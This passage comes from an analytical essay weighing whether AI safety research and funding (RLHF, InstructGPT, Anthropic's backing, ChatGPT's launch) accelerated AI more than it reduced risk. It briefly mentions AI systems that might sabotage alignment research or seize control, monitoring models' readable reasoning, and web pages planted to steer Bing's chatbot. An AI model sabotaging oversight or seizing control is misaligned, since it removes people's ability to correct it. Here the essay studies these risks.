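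By his own account, that wasn't much. He turned down a board seat because he thought it would conflict with his campaigning, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, to represent his concerns. In 2023 he was disappointed that none of the companies he had funded would sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, and said, "Plan A failed." He considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than its competitors but wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be building such models. In 2026 he told Hsu that he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. He now says that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it's much easier to be confident of having an effect than of having a good one. These statements are against his interest, since he profits if Anthropic does well and they cast doubt on what he did with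 his fortune.

The next large sum came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism until his arrest for fraud. Landau-Taylor writes that Anthropic "soon" received $500 million from FTX. FTX invested in the second round, in 2022, so it didn't help to start Anthropic, but it put in about four times as much as the whole first round had raised. Google had invested $300 million by early 2023, but this is weak evidence that somebody else would have replaced FTX's money, because ChatGPT had by then shown how much people wanted such products. In early 2022 an investor had to believe in advanced AI without that evidence, and effective altruists were more likely than most to do so.

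Landau-Taylor goes too far when he says the household of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei "controls" Anthropic. The marriage and the shared house of 2017 are real. But Tallinn, who has watched the company since it began, says its seven co-founders have been fairly equal from the start and that it runs more by consensus than its competitors do.

The movement also provided staff. Landau-Taylor writes that from 2015 to 2022, effective altruists invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences. Anthropic seems to have gained the most from people who care about safety. Mallaby told Ferriss that three years earlier Anthropic had been a "kooky lab which was doing science experiments". He said its safety culture has since made its staff unusually loyal, while other companies keep losing people to higher offers.

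It's difficult to argue that less than half of Anthropic depended on the movement in 2022, and half was the tipping point in the earlier invented example. People with ties to the movement led its first two funding rounds, and its founders left OpenAI in large part because they worried about safety. The best argument for a lower figure is that Amodei had helped build the most impressive language models in the world, and could probably have raised money from ordinary investors for an ordinary company. The share is harder to judge for 2026, because customers and large technology companies have financed most of Anthropic's growth.

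### Links that depend on each other

Each of these estimates takes the earlier events for granted. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, so without DeepMind they would have had less to oppose. Anthropic's founders met and made their names at OpenAI. To use invented numbers, suppose that without the movement's help, DeepMind had a 60% chance of being part of Google by 2014, and something like OpenAI had a 50% chance of starting if it was and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The chance of something like OpenAI starting without the movement is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. An estimate that looked only at 2015, with DeepMind already part of Google, would have been 50%.

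Without OpenAI, fewer companies would have been started to pursue AGI, but there would not necessarily have been much less AI research. OpenAI's researchers and investors would have been free to do something else, and Google, Facebook and others were hiring throughout these years.

Without the AI safety movement, the field might have had a clear leader. According to Tallinn, who has known Hassabis since about 2011, Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use the time to make the technology safe. Tallinn says this plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas move between the companies and none of them is ever far behind. On this account, the movement did its damage by multiplying competitors, and its effect on when AGI arrives hardly matters. But the plan also required Google to let Hassabis stop. Google had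 shareholders and a search business to protect, and Tallinn suspects that Hassabis spends a lot of his effort navigating the company's internal politics.

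## What the technical record shows about safety research and AI progress

Safety researchers who joined AI companies published much of what they built there. Critics most often cite RLHF, a training method that these researchers developed as alignment research and that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. Their papers show fairly clearly that RLHF made language models more useful, but not how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. In 2023, two well-informed people argued about ChatGPT's effect and ended up with estimates that differed by a factor of about five.

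### How RLHF works

A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. If someone asks it a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with more questions, since web pages contain plenty of both. RLHF trains the model towards answers that people like. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

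1. People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer.
3. The first model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that it earns higher scores.

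The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs to learn from. The reward model turns the gap between two scores into a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

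The reward model is only a rough copy of human judgement, so a model that chases high scores too hard will find strange answers that the reward model likes and people don't. OpenAI therefore penalised the model for drifting away from what it had learned in the first step:

adjusted score = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability after step 1)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. With an illustrative β of 0.1, an answer that had become ten times more likely would lose 0.23 points.

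People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't have written either. This is a large part of why the method appealed to researchers who worried about supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI researchers then used it to train language models to summarise short texts and, by 2021, whole books. Ouyang and colleagues present the work on books as practice for a harder problem, because a person can't easily judge a summary of a book they haven't read. They also say that several proposals for aligning superhuman AI use RLHF as a building block. One of these is debate, developed by Geoffrey Irving, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them.

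In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo doubts that these proposals had much to do with the engineering. He thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done almost the same experiments, and that most of the more ambitious methods RLHF was supposed to lead to have never arrived. Sam Marks of Anthropic replies that researchers have to try the simple method first. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, nobody could have told whether the debate had helped or the human ratings alone had produced the result. This is a good scientific reason to study RLHF, but it doesn't explain why anyone had to put it in a product.

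The InstructGPT paper, from OpenAI's alignment team, calls GPT-3 "misaligned" because predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper concedes in a footnote that companies commonly train models on human data before releasing them, but says they do so to improve a particular product, while the alignment team wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. The difference is therefore one of purpose, which nobody could have identified from the code and results alone.

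WebGPT was a second source of ChatGPT. Several alignment researchers, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, had joined the project because of the argument that browsing would make a model more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. He doesn't remember whether the ChatGPT team defended the launch on safety grounds. So there is good evidence of a safety motive for the components, but not for the decision to release them to the public as a free chatbot in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023.

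### What the InstructGPT experiment compared

In the InstructGPT paper's best-known result, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and having more of them usually makes it more capable. RLHF more than made up for the hundredfold difference in size, at least on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent.

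Ngo uses this result against Christiano, who thinks that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good examples of dialogue. When *What just happened?* quotes the result, Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning". If so, a small model with RLHF would have beaten a huge one without it, which would seriously weaken Christiano's claim.

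But the larger model in that comparison was plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that it had the same architecture as InstructGPT but none of its training on human data, not even the supervised step. The mistake is easy to make because the chart Ngo cites does involve a supervised model of 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used it as a baseline, measuring how often people preferred each of the other models to it. The famous result therefore shows that the whole three-step process works, but not how much of the improvement came from the first step, which Christiano would have kept.

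The paper's comparison of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with the supervised model of the same size is more relevant to the dispute. People preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task. So a weaker version of Ngo's conclusion still holds despite his error: RLHF added something substantial that supervised training on OpenAI's examples had not.

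Beth Barnes, whom Ngo credits with the objection, suspects that even this overstates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the model to please the people who judged it. The paper reports a result that partly addresses her objection. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. InstructGPT also received more human help than the supervised model. The supervised model learned from 13,000 prompts with written answers, and InstructGPT learned from those and from 33,000 prompts with ranked answers. If OpenAI had spent the same effort on more and better written examples, the gap might have been smaller. Christiano was imagining supervised training on good dialogues, which this experiment didn't test.

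The paper also shows the method's commercial appeal. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. Training the supervised model took another 4.9, and training InstructGPT took 60, which is under 2% of the original amount. The paper concludes that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was then a better investment than training larger ones. It presents this as good news for safety, because companies might refuse to use an alignment method that made their models worse, a drawback researchers call an "alignment tax". But the methods companies adopt most readily are the ones that improve their products, and these are also the most likely to speed up the industry.

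Greater usefulness and greater safety were not the same thing in these tests:

| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Inventing facts when working from a supplied text | 21% of the time, down from 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers on a test of common falsehoods | About twice as many |
| Toxic answers when asked to be respectful | About 25% fewer |
| Toxic answers with no such request | About the same |
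| Toxic answers when asked to be toxic | Many more |
| Social bias | No improvement |

Most of this fits a model that had become better at following instructions, whether the user wanted a polite answer or abuse. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause harm. During training they had prioritized helpfulness to the user and left harmful requests for later work. In the toxicity tests, the supervised model, which had not gone through the later training step that made the model more popular, was the least toxic, but people liked its answers least, possibly because they were very short.

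### Christiano, Habryka and Bing

Less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He stood by his reasons for doing the work but warned against treating progress on RLHF as automatic progress on alignment. Oliver Habryka disputed the defence at length in the comments on the post.

Christiano thinks RLHF was not very important for selling language models, because training them to imitate good examples works nearly as well. He had seen only modest differences between two models available to OpenAI's customers, text-davinci-002, which was tuned on examples, and text-davinci-003, which was tuned with RLHF. He thinks earlier chatbots failed because their underlying models were much weaker. He also thinks other people would soon have used RLHF anyway. He expected that John Schulman,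 whose team built ChatGPT, would have built it or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and liked to make useful things.

Habryka answered that ChatGPT succeeded where GPT-3 hadn't, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between them. He said that in the year and a half between the two releases (it was closer to two and a half), the only other company to build such a system was Anthropic, whose staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had in fact also trained a chatbot with RLHF, but Irving, another former OpenAI researcher, led that project. Habryka also didn't accept Schulman as an independent replacement, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up AI. Habryka had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial success. He says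 they replied that if this were true, researchers who only wanted capable AI would already be working on it.

That reply assumes that an industry quickly finds every profitable idea, which was clearly too optimistic here. But Habryka's comparison is also weak, because RLHF wasn't the only difference. OpenAI had improved the underlying model between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window, which one commenter thinks explains most of the excitement. Another commenter, who had tested text-davinci-002 with small Turing tests, tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and found it much better at conversation. A third suspected that it simply had a longer memory of the conversation. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell from ChatGPT's success how much any one of them contributed.

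In February 2023, Microsoft's search engine Bing gained a chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, that behaved erratically with users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts, without RLHF. Habryka concluded that he now had the missing comparison between supervised training and RLHF, and that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't.

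The Bing evidence has three weaknesses. First, Gwern was guessing about the training, though Ngo later repeats the guess as fact. Second, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. A commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither had RLHF at the time. Third, Sydney could search the web, and users planted pages to steer its behaviour. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at launch.

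Still, the episode suggests that RLHF may improve a typical answer only slightly while making terrible answers much rarer, a benefit that average scores miss. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about the terrible answers. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He was reflecting on his own company's experience and had nothing obvious to gain by crediting a method he had doubted. Together with the 73.4%, his account makes Habryka's view of the method's usefulness more plausible than Christiano's, though careful supervised training might have closed much of the gap.

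Christiano was defending his own work, which is a reason to discount his judgement that it did little harm. His ties to OpenAI are harder to assess. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021. In September 2026 he joined the board of the non-profit that controls the company, and the committee that oversees its safety practices. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. In the comments on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He said that he owned no OpenAI shares when he later joined the US government and owns none now. That leaves open whether he owned any in January 2023.

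The agreement evidently didn't silence him completely, because in the 2023 exchange he granted that a reasonable person could call the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". In his statement on joining the board, he puts the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He is unlikely to have written that to flatter the company. Ngo objected that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Ngo also left the online workspace of Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers where he considers Christiano the main intellectual influence.

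### From a better chatbot to an earlier date

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano called this unreasonable, arguing that if people credited every model, company and executive decision with an effect that large, the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment. He then corrected his argument, noting that independent influences push in different directions and partly cancel out. A hundred of them, each worth $10 billion, would typically move investment by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

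The two were also counting different things. Habryka guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, so his $10 billion would add only 2–5%. Christiano could accept that figure, and thought such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the $10 billion was aimed at AGI much more directly than most AI investment, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between Microsoft and Google.

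Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated, calculating that $50 billion of spending by one large company would pay for about 55,000 extra people. They guessed that the major companies together would spend about $50 billion. If so, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and Christiano's method would give a longer acceleration.

Habryka and Christiano were both estimating the effect of ChatGPT's launch, but the net-negative claim depends on the effect of the safety researchers' work. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share of his estimate at least 4 to 8 weeks. RLHF's share of Christiano's estimate would be close to zero, since he thought supervised training would have produced nearly the same result. Neither figure measures how much later RLHF would have arrived if nobody worried about safety had worked on it.

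Christiano believed ChatGPT had such an impact because language models were already much better than the public realised, and that people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT's launch brought the boom forward by 15 weeks at most, and AGI by less, because much of the research would have continued in the meantime. This limit applies only to the launch, because without RLHF, GPT-4 might have impressed people less and the boom might have started even later.

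The InstructGPT paper can't settle any of this, even if its results are accurate. The 73.4% figure is how often people preferred one set of answers to another. To convert that into months of faster AI progress, someone would have to know how many more customers those answers attracted, how much investment followed, how quickly that money led to progress, and when another group would have found the same method. Only the first of these has been measured nearly as well as the preference rate.

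### Scaling up language models

Christiano said in the same exchange that the strongest case against people like him was that they had helped train large language models at all, and that RLHF was secondary. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected methods such as debate to start working on one of OpenAI's smaller models, when they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. The researchers could therefore have worked on methods suited to smaller models while they waited for others to build bigger ones.

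Some of his colleagues drew the opposite lesson. *What just happened?* quotes a passage of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* in which Irving recalls struggling at OpenAI to make language models obey instructions. "Then we were like, OK, let's just make the language models stronger," he says. Dario Amodei, who led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, had told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, so safety was one motive among several.

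Mallaby includes Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling that started the race, though Christiano denies supporting the scaling of GPT-2. If Christiano is right, an alignment researcher at OpenAI could want to study language models without wanting to build the largest ones.

DeepMind was slower to take an interest. Ngo, who worked there, remembers its most ambitious AGI team training agents in a virtual world called Gaia, where the agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another. DeepMind's senior scientists thought an AI would need something like a body, or at least an environment to act in. When Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, almost no one but Shane Legg sympathised.

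Then Irving arrived from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had language models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, though according to Mallaby he couldn't say so openly. He urged his new colleagues to do better, and circulated a paper he had written at OpenAI called "Language Is Enough". Hassabis thought that language meant little without experience of the world. Irving answered that people already have that experience and put it into their writing. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and Ngo thinks it was important for Google's later Gemini models.

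Mallaby's account supports Ngo's main point that a safety researcher, Irving, tipped DeepMind towards language models. But Google could still have had them without him. Other parts of the company had built LaMDA by early 2022, and ChatGPT would have forced a change of direction within months of its release. Irving could therefore have sped up DeepMind's turn to language models by about three years at most, and Google's by less. If DeepMind had started later, it might also have caught up quickly by using what others had learned.

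Some researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in simulated worlds. Ngo thinks they were insincere, because anyone so afraid of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to add it to language models. Marks thinks they were right. He points out that today's systems write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read and monitor. The writing may not always reflect what the model is doing, but a simulated animal in Gaia would have produced nothing similar.

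Irving has since conceded, in explaining why he left for the British government's AI Security Institute, that technical safety work in AI companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks and still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he found them uneasy to live with day to day. His admission is believable because he was describing a downside of his own career. It is evidence that the work sped up AI, but not of how much.

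### How far safety and capability overlap

Ren and colleagues tried to measure the overlap more widely in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined many models' results on standard capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety tests. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

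The correlation between safety scores and capability mostly suggests that general AI progress raises safety scores, not that safety research speeds up AI. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, the test may not be measuring anything that safety researchers contributed. In an invented example, a truthfulness score rises from 40% to 60% over two years, and its past relationship with capability would have predicted 58%. At most two of the twenty percentage points then need an explanation other than general progress. Such a result should lower estimates of the benefits of some safety research, but by itself it is not evidence that the research sped up AI.

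The InstructGPT experiment is better suited to that question because it kept the underlying model fixed. People preferred GPT-3's answers after OpenAI applied its training, so the training must have been responsible. Many such before-and-after tests, measuring both safety and usefulness, would show which alignment methods also help sell products, but not who else would have found those methods.

Marks thinks it is basically inevitable that progress on alignment will make AI more commercial, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures. For example, code that only appears to work is a problem for both customers and safety researchers. But he also thinks that companies compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and that very intelligent models would be valuable even if they were poorly aligned.

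One of Ngo's readers argues that safety researchers should leave commercially useful problems alone. A company will solve those problems once they start to hurt its business, so solving them early gains little, while harder and less obvious problems go unstudied. But if the company would have done the work soon anyway, the safety researchers who did it first can't have sped up AI progress by much either. The argument makes such work look more wasteful than destructive, unless the researchers were years ahead of everyone else. Another reader disputes the argument's premise, saying that a company that can't make its current model behave can't release it, and so can't easily pay for the next one. On that view, even routine alignment work helps the industry advance.

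### Automated alignment research

The current dispute is about AI systems that do alignment research. Leike, now at Anthropic, has advocated this for years, and according to *What just happened?*, Anthropic has pushed hard towards it over the past year. Supporters hope that AI will soon do most of the work of making its successors safe. Ngo thinks this repeats what happened with RLHF, because a system that can design experiments, write code and interpret results for alignment can do the same for capabilities. He suggests that if such a programme had existed a few years ago, it might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

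Marks describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI must be useful enough to help make the next one safe, and must not seize control or sabotage the research. He thinks this has some chance of working, so even small improvements in how far people can trust and use each generation matter a great deal. Ngo replies that nobody can reliably tell how close a model is to breaking the chain, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed. A third participant notes that Anthropic's stated programme has so far aimed at fairly simple alignment tasks. That makes it less ambitious than the plan Marks defends, and good results on simple tasks wouldn't show that the rest of the plan would work.

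Whether automation leaves people better prepared depends on how much it speeds up alignment compared with everything else. Marks himself thinks AI helps most with tasks whose results a computer can check, and much less with tasks like investigating an incident and reporting what really happened. A lot of alignment research is of the second kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without automation it would take four years to build a dangerous system and four years to learn how to control it. If automation makes the first twice as fast and the second 1.5 times as fast, the system arrives after two years, when researchers have done only three of the four years' work. People would then be less prepared than without automation, even though alignment research went faster.

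Recent measurements concern AI research in general. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 METR found that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic withheld the most important data from the published report, saying the data could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the calculation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

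OpenAI published more detailed data later that month and found only a small increase on a similar measure, though many of its staff valued the help enough to use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The gap may reflect a real difference between the companies or a difference in methods. If researchers with full access to a company can't agree on how much faster it is moving this year, estimates of how many weeks RLHF saved in 2022 should have very wide margins of error. Neither report separates alignment research from other research, so the ratio that would settle the disagreement between Marks and Ngo is still unknown.

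## Whether the harm exceeded the benefit

To compare the harm of acceleration (*t* × *h*) with the benefits of safety work (*B*), someone has to put both in the same unit. The most convenient one is the chance of a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of AI. Counted in months, the earlier formula for a net-negative result then becomes

months of acceleration × added risk per month > risk removed by safety work

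Suppose that safety work brought powerful AI forward by 12 months, and that each lost month added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The acceleration then cost 1.2 points. If the same work removed 2 points of risk by making AI easier to control, the world is 0.8 points safer for it. If it removed only 0.5 points, the world is 0.7 points worse off. Nobody knows any of the three numbers, and a change in just one of them can reverse the verdict:

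| Months of acceleration | Added risk per month | Risk removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 points | 2 points | 0.8 points safer |
| 12 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points more dangerous |
| 3 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points safer |
| 12 | 0.02 points | 0.5 points | 0.26 points safer |

Harm and benefit are both measured against a world without the safety work. One commenter on *What just happened?* accuses people who defend speeding up AI of a kind of accounting fraud, in which "the positive effects of your actions are considered counterfactual but the negative ones aren't". If a competitor would have released the same chatbot three months later, its makers are responsible for three months of acceleration. Likewise, if a competitor would have found the same safety technique three months later, they can claim only three months of its benefits.

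A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Paul Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits. He is right about the logic, because the commenter's argument leaves out what RLHF did for safety.

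### How much earlier

In a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI made him one of the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not one of the top 10. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The percentage and the days are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

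At 0.1 points a month, four days would add about 0.013 points of risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be about a million expected deaths, so Christiano's defense of the work has to rely on its benefits as well as on the acceleration being small. At the same rate, ChatGPT's launch would have added between 0.02 and 0.09 points by his estimate of one to four weeks of acceleration, and between 0.18 and 0.37 by Oliver Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks. Even at the top of Habryka's range, safety work would have offset the launch if it had removed 0.4 points of risk. But the launch is only part of what critics blame on the movement, and helping to found three companies could have added far more risk.

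*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that progress builds on itself, so a slight push early on can bring catastrophe much closer. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow if AI improves exponentially. If AI's capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10% today, the field would have made the same gain in about 50 days without the discovery. Every later milestone therefore arrives about 50 days early, even though the gap in capability keeps widening.

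The same is true of any curve on which the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. The head start grows only if the discovery also changes something else, for example by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away. ChatGPT plausibly did this, but a paper that only a few specialists read probably didn't.

### What a month is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger as a hazard, the chance each month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total risk of 1 − e^−0.12, or about 11%. Safety research lowers the hazard in every later month, because methods learned now will still help with stronger models. But according to the paper, nobody has measured how much a month of research lowers it. Without that measurement, people can only guess how much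 risk safety work has removed or how much risk a lost month of research adds.

Losing a month may not even add risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which it assumes would take 18 months at full speed. In this model, delay can reduce risk by giving safety researchers more time, but it can also add risk by exposing people to that period's AI systems for longer, if those systems are already dangerous.

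As a hypothetical example, a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe over 18 months of AI development gives a total risk of about 16%. At half speed, the same development takes 36 months. If the extra research cuts the average monthly risk to 0.4%, the total falls to 13%, but if the average falls only to 0.6%, the total rises to 19%. In the second case, anyone who sped up this development would have made the world safer. That defence is of little use for the 2010s, when AI was too weak to cause such a catastrophe. Speeding up AI in that decade reduced the time to prepare without shortening the period of danger.

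Speeding up the race may be worse than starting it early. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before companies replace it. If the movement had started the boom a year early without changing its pace, researchers would have lost a year of preparation at the beginning. If it had doubled the pace, they would have lost time at every stage, including the last, when they have the best tools and the most realistic examples of dangerous behaviour. Critics accuse the movement of both, but the estimates for ChatGPT give only the number of weeks lost, not the stage at which they were lost.

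### The overhang argument

People who worry about overhang believe that some of the time lost to early progress is regained later. If companies use up the easy gains while chips are scarce and budgets are small, progress will be slower when AI is more dangerous.

Christiano argued that without his own work on RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. Similarly, he would rather live in a world where training a transformative AI system costs $10 billion than one where it costs $1 billion, since a company that starts from a small budget can still scale up very quickly. He also expects most of the useful safety research to happen when AI is close to being dangerous, which makes late months more valuable than early ones. He thinks these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

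In the discussion of Conjecture's post, a defender of the argument suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because chip production, hiring and investment take time regardless. The world then loses a year now and gets half a year back later, which breaks even if later years are twice as valuable for safety. But the same person thought that faster progress had probably become net harmful around the time of GPT-3. So even on this defender's view, the argument supports work before 2020 better than it supports the release of ChatGPT.

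Another commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that using up an overhang is clearly good only if someone is almost certain to use it up anyway and doing it early has no further effects. Such effects could include more investment after an impressive demonstration, or new discoveries made by having the better system for longer. ChatGPT fails the second condition, since investment surged after its release. An early release that fails these conditions could still do more good than harm, but the benefit would not be certain.

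Richard Ngo complains that people always assumed something else would slow AI down later. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is whatever no safety researcher has decided to work on yet. People in the field have helped AI researchers get American visas, and others have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. If they speed up every ingredient of AI progress, nothing is left to slow it down later.

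Chips were the best candidate for a lasting limit because factories take years to build, but Ngo thinks the boom has made even this limit less likely to last. He notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. If early progress attracts that much money, it also speeds up chip production.

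Ngo's main objection is that several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress explodes without any more chips. In that case a shortage of chips wouldn't slow progress at the end, and the people who hurried to reduce the overhang would only have brought the explosion closer. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen himself, but he accuses others of inconsistency for taking it seriously while also defending the effort to reduce the overhang.

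The objection seriously weakens the claim that early progress makes later progress slower, but it does less to weaken the claim that fewer chips would make the dangerous stage safer. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, an intelligence explosion that starts two years early has a quarter of the chips, and so perhaps a quarter as many AI researchers working at once. Whether that would allow useful extra time depends on how fast the software improves and whether the early start has itself enlarged the stock of chips. Sam Marks, who defends much of Christiano's record, says the arguments about overhang seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

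### What safety work may have achieved

Marks thinks Ngo assumes the benefits were close to zero. He lists ways today's AI could be much worse. Models this capable could do a great deal of harm, and they mostly don't because they refrain, with some help from safeguards. They could also reason in a form nobody can read. And they could be very good at tasks with a measurable result, such as making money, but almost useless for investigating how an AI system behaved or helping to align the next one.

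Marks has a stake in the answer. He has offered to change course if such work made things worse, so the evidence could count against him, but he would be one of the people judging it. He also acknowledges that he publishes less of his work than he used to, partly because some of it makes models more commercially valuable and colleagues may not want to help competitors. Safety research reduces risk less when only one company can use it.

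Ngo agrees that many things have gone much better than expected. He thinks in most of these cases "we 'got lucky'", and he is wary of concluding from good results that the strategy was good. Marks accepts that luck played a large part and that it's important to separate luck from what safety researchers achieved.

Marks's own account makes that hard. He says all three advantages probably owe a lot to companies having built AI from language models. These learn from human writing, and many researchers think current systems behave well mainly because training picks out a decent character from the many in that writing. Safety researchers can take credit for this only to the extent that they helped language models win out over other approaches, such as DeepMind's simulated worlds. But critics blame them for the same thing. If Geoffrey Irving tipped DeepMind towards language models, that counts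 as both a benefit and a harm. If language models would have won anyway, both were small. The second possibility has some support, because Google researchers working on language rather than safety invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and Christiano says Alec Radford's work on training it to predict text had no connection to alignment.

The safeguards and the training in good behaviour are easier to credit to safety researchers. Before-and-after tests like OpenAI's on InstructGPT could show how much these methods reduce deception, sabotage and help for criminals, but again not whether someone else would have developed them. The movement can claim the most credit for work on problems that customers don't notice, since companies have their own reasons to fix the rest.

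Ngo declined when asked for a fuller account of the benefits, because he distrusts such counterfactuals here as he does elsewhere. His position is consistent, but it leaves the benefit unestimated, and nobody can conclude that the harm was larger without that estimate. Marks has named benefits but hasn't estimated the size of any of them either.

### Harms that don't depend on timing

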